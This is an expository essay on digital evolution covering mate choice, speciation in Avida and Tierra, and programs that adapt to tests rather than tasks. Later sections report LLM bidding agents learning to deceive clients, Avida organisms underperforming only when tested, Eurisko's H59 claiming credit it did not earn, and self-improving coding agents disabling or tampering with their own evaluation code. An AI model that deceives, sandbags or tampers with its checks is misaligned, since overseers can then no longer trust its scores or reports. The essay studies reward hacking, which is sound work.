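A preference can also spread because the display indicates the male's quality. On the good-genes explanation, males in better condition display more, so choosy females have offspring that survive better. In Fisher's process, the only benefit to choosy females is that their sons attract mates. Price et al. (1993) add that a female may benefit directly if the males she prefers help her survive or raise more young.

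In *Runaway Sexual Selection Leads to Good Genes* (2012), Chandler, Ofria and Dworkin studied the first two explanations in Avida. They added instructions that let programs become male or female, develop a display, and prefer males with larger displays. Each population began with one male and one female that could only reproduce. It then evolved for at least 8,000 generations, with room for 3,600 programs of 200 instructions each. Females mated at random unless they executed a preference instruction. Choosing a mate used 0, 50 or 200 processor cycles, depending on the treatment, and each treatment had 20 populations.

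To test for good genes, Chandler and colleagues let females judge males by how much processor time they had earned, which closely reflects viability. In control populations, females could prefer only a display that was fixed at zero in every male. Choosy females became significantly more common when they could judge males by processor time. A heavy penalty for choosiness reversed much of this increase, and choosiness tended to decline after its initial spread.

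A second set of runs tested whether preferences and displays reinforce each other. When both could evolve, females became choosier than in populations where the display could not vary, and males evolved larger displays than in populations where females could not choose. Fitness penalties again made choosy females less common. Chandler and colleagues call the mutual reinforcement runaway selection. Their comparison shows that preference and display promote each other, which is the core of Fisher's idea, but it doesn't test whether the two met Lande's condition for instability.

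At first, the display in these runs had no connection with a male's ability to survive or earn processor time. Over the generations, however, males with larger displays came to be more viable. To find out whether offspring benefited, Chandler and colleagues produced 10,000 offspring from random pairings in each evolved population. The offspring of males with larger displays were more viable, and this relationship was generally stronger where females had been able to choose.

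A common explanation for such honesty is that displays are handicaps, requiring so many resources that only males in good condition can produce large ones. In the main experiment, a male had to repeat an instruction many times to build up a large display. When Chandler and colleagues replaced that instruction with one that used almost no resources to set the display to any number in the program's memory, displays still became indicators of viability.

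Displays came to indicate viability because both depended on some of the same code. When Chandler and colleagues randomly mutated the genomes of evolved males, mutations that reduced viability also tended to reduce the display. The researchers suggest that preferences for such displays were the most successful because they gave females both attractive sons and viable offspring. Two observations support this: preferences spread before displays became good indicators of viability, and displays were better indicators in populations with more choosy females.

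Preferences probably arose more easily here than in nature, because one mutation almost anywhere in the genome could insert a preference instruction. Some females were choosy even in the control populations, where choosing was useless. Recombination also helped, because each mating swapped only one stretch of code, so genes for preference and display often stayed together. More frequent exchange would have broken up these combinations and slowed the process.

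### How signals disappear

Sexual signals can also disappear after they have evolved. *Context matters* (Weigel, Testa and colleagues, 2015) studied this in a version of Avida where programs broadcast a signal to their neighbours. The signal only made its sender a candidate for mating. Each receiver stored up to eight signals and chose the sender that had earned the most processor time.

Weigel and colleagues set the strength of this preference at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. They also tried five population sizes, from about 340 to 7,100 programs, and placed the signalling and receiving genes either next to each other or as far apart as possible. In half of the treatments, a program that had received no signal could not mate, while in the other half it mated at random. They ran each combination 50 times for about 700 generations. They report 7,500 runs in total, though the treatments they list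 come to 5,000.

Populations lost their signals completely only when the preference was zero. A preference of 25% was enough to maintain signalling, and stronger preferences had no significant further effect. Without a preference, optional signals became useless, and chance could eliminate them, especially in small populations. Where mating required a signal, populations without a preference quickly went extinct, because receivers that ignored signals could not find a mate. Populations lost more signalling when the two genes were far apart, but only where mating required a signal.

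These results suggest that even weak mate choice can protect a signal against chance loss. But the experimenters fixed the strength of the preference, so it could not evolve. In Chandler and colleagues' populations, preferences could evolve, and they declined when choosing a mate reduced fitness enough. Signals may therefore disappear in practice mainly because choosing becomes too great a disadvantage.

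### Mate choice as a way of searching

In the 1990s, the psychologists Geoffrey Miller and Peter Todd proposed that mate choice could make evolution better at finding solutions, including in computer programs designed for that purpose. They argued that preferences for indicators of quality would speed up improvement, because good candidates would get more mates as well as survive longer. Preferences for arbitrary displays would help populations explore and could also divide them into separate species.

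The exploration argument addresses a common problem in evolutionary search, in which a population reaches a solution that every small change makes worse, even though a much better one exists further away. Selection for survival alone keeps the population where it is, but mate preferences can move it far enough to reach the better solution. In the stable example above, females' preferences moved the trait from 0 to 1.43 against selection for survival. If a better solution for survival lay near 1.43, the population could now find it.

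An arbitrary mating preference is unrelated to where the better solutions are, and in most directions its pull would only make the population worse at surviving. Exploration by mate choice therefore helps only if good solutions are common enough, or if many populations drift in different directions and the successful ones replace the rest.

The argument about indicators has better support. Genetic models show that when males in better condition display more, sexual selection can raise a population's average fitness and help it adapt faster. Chandler and colleagues found that such indicators can evolve from arbitrary displays, which suggests that a designer might not need to specify them. But they did not measure whether populations with mate choice adapted faster, and named this as a question for future work. A designer who already has a reliable score for each candidate may gain little from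 indicators, because the software can use the score to decide which candidates reproduce.

### Could mate choice arise unprompted?

None of the self-copying programs described so far evolved mate choice without an instruction for it. In the Avida experiments, mate choice arose after the experimenters built in the means. Selection then determined whether preferences spread in Chandler and colleagues' populations, but Weigel and colleagues set even the strength of the preference themselves.

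In most other systems, mate choice had little or no opportunity to appear. Barricelli's number patterns and the programs in Coreworld exchanged code with whatever was next to them. BFF pairs programs at random, and a successful copier overwrites its partner instead of combining with it.

Tierra offered a better opportunity for sexual selection. Its programs searched for other programs' code by pattern, and the patterns evolved, so a program's genome influenced whose code it used. If these encounters had regularly produced offspring with code from both programs, a pattern could have spread just because it attracted more partners, which would have been a simple form of sexual selection. Ray reported that parasites mixed code but not which programs contributed it, so we can't tell from his account whether anything like this happened.

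Mate choice is also likely to be rare among programs that can copy themselves without a partner. Recombination first has to be worthwhile, and in Misevic's experiments asexual copying usually did better unless conditions changed quickly and rewards were large. Programs then need a way to tell potential partners apart before exchanging code. Finally, the benefit of choosing has to outweigh the processor time it takes. Compulsory mating, as in Chandler and colleagues' system, removes the first obstacle, and the instructions they added largely removed the second.

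### Choosing a contractor is not choosing a mate

Competition for contracts is the nearest thing to courtship among language-model agents. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, created 50 business scenarios in which two agents bid for a job. Each bidder received a private profile of its true abilities, costs and limitations. A client agent chose a winner using only the bidders' public statements, and an auditing agent compared those statements with the profiles. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

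Ying and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions neither permitted nor prohibited deception, the models' success rates rose from 2–10% before the rewriting to 20–48% after it. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood was already 84–94%, depending on the model, and rose to 90–98%. The share of individual turns containing deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points.

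Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes such agents drift towards deception. The agents' success rates multiplied, however, while the frequency of deception rose much less, so they probably also improved their bids in other ways or told more convincing lies.

Agents told to pursue honesty could still win, and Gemini won every bid under that guidance. The strategies they developed worked less well in nine unfamiliar scenarios, where Qwen won 67% of bids, compared with 100% after guidance to deceive. Ying and colleagues infer that deception transfers more easily to new situations than honesty does.

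The experiment gives little evidence about how well honest bidding would do, because the agents guided towards honesty still deceived the client. With this guidance, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 typical of agents without guidance, but in a smaller share of turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as extra rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

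Bidding resembles mate choice in that candidates differ in a quality the chooser cannot observe, so the chooser has to rely on how they advertise themselves. In Avida, displays stayed informative because the same mutations affected both display and viability. The bidding agents had no such link, since the scenario fixed their abilities and rewriting the instructions changed only how they presented themselves. False claims also had no lasting consequences, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may not capture the long-term effects of reputation.

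But the client and the winning bidder have no offspring. The client contributes no code or instructions to a new agent, and winning a contract does not cause anyone to copy the winner. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, note that the bidding agents change individually, without selection in a population. In that respect, they are more like a person learning from experience than an evolving lineage.

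If developers copied the instructions of agents that won contracts, persuasive bidding could spread. This would be sexual selection only if each new agent combined instructions from two parents. Fisher's process would also require new agents to inherit the client's preferences along with the winner's way of bidding. A preference for confident bids could then spread together with confident bidding, even if confidence was unrelated to the quality of the work.

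## How one lineage becomes several species

Most digital organisms never mate, so researchers can't use hybrids to tell species apart. *A Comparison of the Effects of Random and Selective Mass Extinctions* (Yedid, Stredwick and colleagues, 2012) compares digital organisms to asexual bacteria, where every individual could count as a separate lineage and researchers have to define species afterwards. Depending on the experiment, researchers have defined digital species by genome length, the tasks programs perform, distance on the family tree or, where programs recombine, the fitness of hybrids.

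### Tierra's size classes

In one run of 526 million instructions, Ray counted 366 size classes, or genome lengths, and 93 of them reached a population of at least five. Another run, of 2.56 billion instructions, produced 1,180 size classes, and 367 of them reached that population.

These totals cover a whole run, and far fewer size classes lasted. After the first 100 million instructions, a soup typically contained about a dozen persistent size classes. In Ray's longest runs, one or two size classes dominated for long periods, with chaotic periods in between. At the most chaotic times, no program produced offspring of its own length, so a miscopied program could add a size class to the total without founding a lineage.

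Size classes also don't match ways of living. The ancestor and the hyperparasite 80gai share a size class, while hosts of 79 and 80 instructions can live in much the same way despite being in different classes. Most of the 32^80 (about 10^120) possible programs of 80 instructions surely can't copy themselves. But within several days, Ray's automatic archive collected over 29,000 self-copying genotypes from a little over 300 size classes.

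The lasting coexistence of Tierra's hosts and parasites is better evidence of speciation than these counts. Programs that didn't exploit others had less room to diverge. As Fortuna and colleagues point out, Tierra selected only for rapid copying, so these programs all competed to do the same thing.

### Why it can help to be rare

Two types can coexist for long only if each does better when it is rare, a pattern biologists call negative frequency-dependent selection. Otherwise the type that copies itself faster takes over, or chance eventually eliminates one of them. The advantage of being rare arises easily when the types use up different resources.

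Suppose a soup always holds 1,000 programs and receives 900 units of resource A and 900 of resource B each generation. Each program uses only one resource, shares it equally with the other users, and leaves offspring in proportion to the amount it gets. If 900 programs use A and 100 use B, each A user gets 1 unit and each B user gets 9. Each group gets 900 units in total, so both leave the same number of offspring, and the next generation contains about 500 of each type. Any later imbalance corrects itself in the same way.

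This advantage disappears when resources are plentiful. Suppose an A user can process at most 20 units per generation and a B user at most 16. With 12,000 units of each resource, the population settles at 750 A users and 250 B users, each getting 16 units. Above 16,000 units, A users get more than 16 each even when they fill the whole soup. B users can't match that however rare they are, so they die out.

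Coexistence also requires a trade-off. If there are 900 units of each resource and 500 programs that specialize in each, every specialist gets 1.8 units. A program that used both resources at full efficiency would get 3.6 units and displace both kinds of specialist. The specialists avoid displacement only if using both resources makes a program less than half as efficient at each, for example because the extra code takes too much processor time.

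### Splitting in a shared environment

In early Avida experiments, the reward for a task stayed the same however many programs performed it. But in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues linked nine logical tasks to nine resources that ran down with use. Within a run, all nine resources flowed in at the same rate. Between runs, that rate varied over six orders of magnitude, with 25 runs at each rate. The population stayed at 3,000 programs of 100 instructions each, and newborns replaced programs chosen at random. There were no parasites or predators, and every program had access to the same resources.

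Each run began with a single type of program that could copy itself but could not perform any of the tasks. Chow and colleagues identified species by the family tree alone, grouping programs separated by few genotype changes since their last common ancestor.

The number of species was highest at intermediate rates of supply. When resources were very scarce, the rewards didn't make up for the processor time that tasks took, so programs that lived on their basic ration prevailed. When resources were extremely plentiful, a single species won because it grew fastest, using only the resources for the simplest tasks. At intermediate rates, programs that used a neglected resource benefited from being rare, and lineages split early and permanently. No run ended with more than six species, even though there were nine resources. The number levelled off, and occasionally a new species displaced two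 older ones at once.

Two checks make this much stronger evidence than Tierra's size classes. First, Chow and colleagues ran an evolved community with mutation turned off. Its species could increase from low numbers, and the community quickly settled into a stable balance. Second, the groups they had identified from ancestry also differed in the resources they used. In a community of six species, each used more of at least one resource than any other did. One used a single resource, while another used five and was the main user of two. The division of resources varied from run to run with no obvious pattern.

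The pattern did not change substantially when the experimenters started runs from a different ancestor or introduced species that had evolved at other rates of resource supply. But they held the population at 3,000 throughout. Outside the simulation, a richer supply might support a larger population, which would use up more of the resources, so coexistence might continue at higher rates of supply.

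Even established branches can disappear if the supply of resources falls. Yedid and colleagues let Avida communities evolve for 100,000 time units, cut the inflow of resources to a hundredth for 5,000 units, then restored it for another 100,000. During the shortage, programs that copied themselves quickly and did little else took over. Before it, 87% of communities had a last common ancestor from the first 5,000 time units, so their oldest branches were still alive. At the end of the experiment, only 27% had one that old.

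For comparison, Yedid and colleagues killed all but four of 3,600 programs at random in other communities. Afterwards, 56% of these communities still had a last common ancestor from the earliest period. A shortage that favoured one way of living therefore did more lasting damage to old branches than randomly killing 99.9% of the population.

### Separate populations and unfit hybrids

When programs recombine, differences in how they live may not be enough to keep them distinct, because interbreeding can mix their genomes again. Anderson and Harmon (2014), in *Ecological and Mutation-Order Speciation in Digital Organisms*, measured how far two populations of recombining Avida programs lost the ability to produce fit hybrids. They compared two routes:

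- In ecological speciation, populations adapt to different environments.
- In mutation-order speciation, populations adapt to the same environment, but different helpful mutations happen to become established in each. The resulting pieces of code may then work badly together.

Anderson and Harmon let one population evolve for about 42,000 generations. They then took random samples from it and placed 1,000 programs in each of two compartments. Depending on the treatment, the compartments rewarded different new tasks, the same new tasks, or the same tasks as before. New environments rewarded either two tasks or 34. Anderson and Harmon also tried eight rates of migration, from none to complete mixing. Each combination had 20 runs of about 850 generations, making 1,120 in total.

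After each run, they made 1,000 hybrids, each with one parent from each compartment, and compared the hybrids' fitness with that of each parent in the parent's own environment. They also measured genetic divergence between the compartments on a scale from 0 (the same mix of genetic variants in both) to 1 (complete separation). The divergence figures below come from the runs with two new tasks or with the old tasks.

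| Tasks rewarded in the two compartments | Hybrid fitness, no migration | Divergence, no migration | Divergence, 1% migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as before | over 99% | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Same new tasks | about 83% | 0.30–0.31 | 0.02 |
| Different new tasks | about 55% | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Without migration, the compartments diverged genetically by about the same amount in all three treatments, yet hybrid fitness differed greatly. About 90% of the genetic differences had no effect on fitness. Distance on a family tree can therefore be misleading on its own, so it matters that the species in the 2004 experiment also used different resources.

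The 55% figure partly reflects how Anderson and Harmon measured fitness. A hybrid needed both parents' tasks to match each parent in that parent's own environment, and fewer than 10% of hybrids in the two-task runs could perform all four. Even a purebred program would score below 100% by this measure if it couldn't perform the other compartment's tasks.

Anderson and Harmon also tested directly for incompatible code by putting each parent's contribution to a hybrid into the ancestral genome and checking whether it could perform a task there that the hybrid could not. About 27% of hybrids between differently adapted populations contained such an incompatibility, compared with 8% and 13% in the two sets of runs where both compartments rewarded the same new tasks. Adapting to different environments therefore produced more incompatible code, apart from any effect of the number of tasks a hybrid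 needed.

When one offspring in a hundred migrated to the other compartment, hybrids between populations with the same new tasks were over 98% as fit as their parents, but the barrier between populations with different tasks stayed almost as strong as without migration. Even at 10% migration, hybrids between populations with different tasks were only 74% as fit as their parents when each environment rewarded 34 tasks, though they were 97% as fit when each rewarded two.

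A helpful mutation spreads through both populations if their environments are identical, but it has no advantage in an environment that doesn't reward it. In one pair of identical 34-task environments, a migration rate of one in 100,000, or about 17 migrants in a whole run, was enough to prevent a reproductive barrier. Anderson and Harmon suspect that one or a few very beneficial mutations crossed over and spread.

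The two routes reduced hybrid fitness by more similar amounts when the experimenters made hybrids by choosing each instruction at random from either parent, instead of swapping a single stretch of code. Hybrid fitness then fell by 33–48% for populations with different tasks and by 43–53% for those with the same tasks. Swapping a single stretch, which Misevic had found to favour compact tasks, had hidden many incompatibilities because it left the code for a task intact.

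None of these barriers was complete, since hybrids remained fairly fit on average, and the programs had no means of choosing mates. The incompatibilities arose on their own, but the experimenters imposed the separation that allowed them to accumulate.

### Can mate preferences split a population?

Barricelli reported that his number patterns branched into species that couldn't interbreed, although the patterns had no mating preferences. In *On the Sympatric Origin of Species* (1991), Todd and Miller studied whether mating preferences could split a population without separate compartments, different resources or any other natural selection.

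In their models, two numbers describe an individual's traits, so each individual is a point on a square. Individuals prefer mates that resemble themselves or, in some versions, one of their parents. Miller and Todd (1993), in *Evolutionary wanderlust*, describe how a population of 100 reproduces:

- The program picks two individuals, at random if there is no natural selection.
- Each accepts the other with a probability that is highest for an ideal match and falls steadily to zero as the difference grows. The program multiplies the two probabilities to get the chance of mating.
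- If they mate, they have two offspring, whose genes come from both parents with occasional mutations. If not, the program tries another partner for the first individual, up to 500 times.
- This continues until 50 matings have produced the next generation.

Suppose the probability that an individual accepts a mate falls linearly from 1 for an identical mate to 0 for one 0.1 away. Both must accept, so two individuals 0.02 apart mate with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and two that are 0.08 apart with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Mutation and chance spread the population out, and sometimes a gap opens in the middle. Individuals in the gap have few suitable partners and tend to leave fewer offspring. Once the groups on either side are more than 0.1 apart, they no longer exchange genes, so they count as separate species.

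In Todd and Miller's *Biodiversity through sexual selection*, groups that had split apart often drifted back together. Todd and Miller consider this extremely unlikely in nature and attribute it to their model having only two traits. But the groups also live in the same way, so no ecological difference keeps them apart. They share a fixed 100 places and neither has an advantage when rare, so chance would eventually eliminate one of them even if they never merged.

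Populations rarely split when individuals preferred mates that differed from a parent in a particular direction, such as larger ones, because the whole population shifted together. To get both splitting and rapid divergence, Todd and Miller slowed the effect of mutations, kept the preferred differences small and made individuals very choosy. The new species still stayed fairly close together and frequently merged. Mate preferences can therefore split a population in this model under suitable settings, but the results give little reason to expect lasting species from preferences alone.

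Todd and Miller also point to the many species of animals and flowering plants, where mates or pollinators make choices. This is weak evidence, because these groups differ from others in many ways, and researchers are more likely to notice and classify large organisms.

Later work gives ecology a larger role. *On the origin of species by sympatric speciation* describes a model in which individuals compete for resources and a preference for similar mates can evolve. Groups that used different resources often stopped interbreeding, even without geographic separation. This happened whether individuals judged similarity by the trait that determined their resource use or by an unrelated marker. With a marker, an association between the marker and resource use first had to arise by chance.

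Grether and Hopkins (2024) review the biological research in *Sexual Selection and Speciation* and conclude that formal theory has confirmed only a few of the proposed ways for sexual selection to create species. They consider mechanisms involving ecological divergence more likely to work than those involving only changes in preferences or displays.

### When separate lineages become more alike

Lineages can also converge on the same strategy. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other in a shared memory. Each run starts with one program. In every later round, the language model repeatedly rewrites programs to find one that does well against all the previous champions, which stay unchanged. The best becomes the next champion. In a battle between N programs lasting T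 steps, the programs still running at each step share N/T points, so a program gains by surviving and by eliminating others.

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists defeated or tied with 96.3% of the human programs, but each specialist did so against only 27.9% on average. Specialists were therefore easy to evolve but vulnerable to unfamiliar opponents.

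The researchers then did 96 runs of many rounds, each starting from a different human-written program. They tested the champions against 317 human programs that had played no part in their evolution. Over the rounds, champions on average defeated or tied with more of these opponents. One of the best defeated 80.1% of them and defeated or tied with 84.5%. Champions from different runs also became more similar in their results against the various opponents, though this convergence was weak and didn't occur in every run. Extrapolating the trend, Kumar and colleagues estimate that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

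Kumar and colleagues compared the programs' source code using text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, and found that the code did not converge; the variation between runs stayed roughly constant. Embeddings measure what code does only indirectly, but they captured something relevant to performance, since a simple formula based on them accounted for 44% of the variation in how widely successful the programs were.

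The result resembles Anderson and Harmon's, in which populations with the same new tasks evolved different code to do the same things. It is also evidence against the idea that the champions became alike just because one language model kept making the same kinds of edits, since that would probably have made their code more alike too. But the experiment had no comparison runs with random edits, so it can't rule out that the model influenced behaviour.

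The growing list of opponents probably favours generalists, since a program that exploits one opponent's weakness gains little if it loses to the rest. Programs that face only the latest champion can fall into cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In such a cycle, a type can gain when the opponent it beats is common. Lengthening the list from one previous champion to ten reduced the number of these three-way cycles by 77%.

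These runs can't show whether a free population of Core War programs would split into species, because each round produces only one new champion. Within a round, the software also preserves variety artificially. It sorts programs by how many threads they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each kind. A program with an unusual combination can therefore survive even if it fights badly. When Kumar and colleagues removed this protection, the search produced worse programs, especially in later rounds.

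### Several species or one winner

In the experiments, a lineage of programs that don't recombine is more likely to split when several resources run down with use and no program can use all of them well. Parasites can also make splitting more likely, because they put common types of host at a disadvantage. A single type is more likely to take over if every program faces the same test, or if resources are so scarce or so plentiful that one way of living is best everywhere.

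Programs that recombine need a barrier to interbreeding to become separate species, because interbreeding can undo a split. Populations in different environments can stay separate even with some migration between them, but populations in the same environment need almost complete isolation. Preferences for similar mates can help separate groups, but the groups are more likely to last if they also use different resources.

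Speciation therefore counts as partly unprompted. Nobody designed Tierra's programs to divide into hosts and parasites, or assigned Avida's lineages to particular resources. But the clearest cases of several self-sufficient species coexisting come from Avida, where the experimenters had supplied nine resources.

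## Programs that adapt to the test instead of the task

The Core War champions became generalists because each had to do well against a growing list of opponents. In that case, the test favoured the kind of program the test's designers wanted. But selection favours any program that passes the test, including one that passes without doing the intended task.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution. It scores each variant of a program by how many human-written tests the variant passes, and gives high scorers more offspring. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that when researchers tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, it produced a variant that always returned an empty list. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another GenProg project, the score penalised processor use, and variants evolved that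 slept forever. In a third, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave perfect marks to that variant and all its peers.

Shortcuts like these are often simpler than real solutions, so random changes tend to find them first. Making a program return nothing may take one edit, while repairing it may take several that work together. The collection compares this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people target it.

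### Holding back under test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, encountered a subtler case while studying how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations. Programs could evolve to tolerate mutations, but they could also gain by performing tasks that earned extra processor time, which let them copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study mutation tolerance without this second effect. So whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It eliminated any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the others.

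Copying speeds stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the programs' normal inputs. This helped, but copying speeds still rose. Programs now used the randomness of the inputs to perform the helpful tasks only some of the time. A program that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

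A simplified calculation shows why performing a task only some of the time could be an advantage. Suppose that a task doubles copying speed, that half of all offspring carry a new mutation and are therefore tested, and that a program is eliminated if it performs the task during the test. A program that always performs the task copies itself twice as fast but loses half its offspring, so it grows no faster than one that never performs it. A program that performs the task half the time copies itself 1.5 times as fast on average and loses only a quarter of its offspring. Its growth rate is 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 times that of either alternative.

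Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage as the experiment ran and eliminating any program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This probably worked because the rule applied to copying in the main population, where a program that slowed its copying to avoid elimination would lose the benefit of being fast.

The organisms could do what the collection describes as playing dumb without knowing about the test or having any aim. Mutations changed how programs responded to various inputs. The test removed fast copiers that ran at full speed while being tested, but missed those that happened to run slower then. The Z80 programs that skipped their copying routine when tested evolved in much the same way.

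### A rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

A program can also raise its score by interfering with the scoring. This happened in Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built to discover useful concepts and rules of thumb in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and war games. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that every rule had a "worth" of up to 1,000 and a record of its creator. Other things being equal, Eurisko gave priority to rules with higher worth. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the records at first listed Lenat as the creator of every rule, but more and more of them came to list one of Eurisko's own rules instead.

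One of the first rules that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat monitored it and found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 was in effect a parasite on the scoring system. It depended on other rules to make the discoveries it took credit for. Like Tierra's first parasites, it took nothing directly from its hosts but competed with them, in H59's case for running time. An entry on the forum LessWrong compares the rule to a virus because the credit would make Eurisko use it more often.

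The comparison is less exact for reproduction, since a high worth did not in itself copy a rule. But Eurisko treated its own rules as operators, and one rule suggested generalising any operator with many successful uses. Undeserved credit could therefore have given H59 modified descendants, though Lenat does not report any.

Ordinary safeguards would not have stopped such rules, because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered the safeguards too. Lenat eventually moved a small amount of code to a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the system could not modify. Tierra also protects code from being overwritten, but it protects each program's code, whereas Lenat protected the means of judging the rules.

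Exploiting a loophole isn't a failure when the goal is to win under the given rules. Eurisko also designed the fleets with which Lenat won national tournaments of a space-battle game in 1981 and 1982. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that such tricks had little application to real naval design, but the aim was to win the tournament.

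In all these systems, people controlled at least part of the selection and could repair it. GenProg's users rewrote their tests, and Ofria replaced the filter. Lenat checked Eurisko's runs about every 12 hours and removed rules that seemed invalid or undesirable. Such repairs require someone who notices the problem and can change how programs are selected, and an uncontrolled population may have no such person.

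The anecdotes also can't show how often selection goes wrong in this way. The collection's editors chose 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, and researchers had little reason to submit experiments that went as planned.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Later systems apply selection to language-model agents that edit their own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents one named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so this system tests each new version on programming problems instead.

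It starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its working descendants. An agent with score α (between 0 and 1) and n working offspring becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

The first factor favours high scorers, and the second favours agents with few offspring. Among agents with no offspring, one that solves 50% of the problems is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%. Once the higher scorer has nine working offspring, the two are about equally likely to be chosen if the other still has none. Only agents with perfect scores cannot become parents.

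A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts and proposes one improvement, which the parent applies to a copy of its own code. The offspring otherwise inherits the parent's tools, prompts and procedures. The underlying language model stays the same, and the agents cannot edit the rules that choose parents or maintain the archive. In the main run, only 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest.

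After 80 new agents, the best one solved 50.0% of a set of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions without some of these features:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (a second benchmark) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
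| Parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Some of the gain was probably specific to the problems used for selection. Scores rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on those 50 Polyglot problems, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Picking the best of many agents also favours those that scored well by luck, which could explain part of the difference.

Other results suggest real improvement. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench problems, while the first agent solved 19.0% with the same model. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, beating the first agent by little more than one percentage point with two other models.

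In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that would stop claiming to have used tools they had not used. One variant still had this fault but achieved a perfect score after only two modifications, because it had disabled the means of detecting the fault despite instructions to leave that part alone. A different variant made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. They could identify the cheating because the archive recorded every change.

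### How often self-modifying agents tamper with their tests

Several systems have since extended the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley–Gödel Machine guides evolution by measuring how productive an agent's whole branch of the family tree is. Like Ofria's final remedy, it judges lineages, but a flaw in the benchmark could still distort this measure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another successor, Hyperagents, which lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

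*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to search the published records of self-improving agents for changes that compromised how the agents ran, scored, selected or recorded their work. The model flagged at least one such change in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 73.6% of Hyperagents' iterations. In Hyperagents, 59% of the findings concerned code that evaluates results.

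These percentages include faults such as incomplete records, whether or not they helped the agent, so they are not rates of deliberate or even successful cheating. In tests with planted changes, the auditor found 74.9% of the bad ones but also flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The false-alarm rate in practice might be lower, because the planted harmless edits looked more like tampering than most ordinary edits would.

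Some findings from the first ten iterations persisted to the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. The final best agents averaged 3.5 findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in Hyperagents. These changes could have persisted even if selection did not favour them, because each agent inherits its parent's whole code. A flaw can therefore spread along with a useful change unless a later edit removes it.

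Comparing a test score with real performance gives a more direct measure. In an earlier study that Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) include in *SpecBench*, agents repeatedly rewrote code to improve an easily computed measure of its quality. The rewrites improved this measure without improving performance on the real task in 73.8% of optimisations on a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, and in 46.8% on a benchmark of algorithm problems.

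Many of the same researchers later found that this behaviour can decline as agents rewrite themselves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which one agent rewrites another that improves code for AI research. The agent being rewritten sees only a public score for its solutions. AIDE² uses scores on hidden data to decide whether to keep a new version, so a version that merely exploits the public score gains little.

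In an eight-day run, AIDE² produced 99 modified agents and accepted seven as improvements. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the first, middle and last agents on tasks not used in selection. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and the researchers checked whether the gains remained when the programs were used in a real training run. The share of cases in which an agent improved only the test score fell from 55% to 39% and then to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years.

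The fall was from about 21 to 12 of only 38 cases, and all three agents came from one run. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes caused it. One new rule, meant to avoid choosing solutions with lucky scores, never changed a choice when they replayed it. A fixed reminder that hidden data would decide the score may have helped.

The last agent also repaired a scoring script that crashed on every test case if any one of them failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that it fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But a script that crashed less often could have raised the agent's own grade, so selection could have favoured the repair for that reason alone. The repair also shows that the agent's code could affect part of the evaluation, the kind of access Lenat had to remove.

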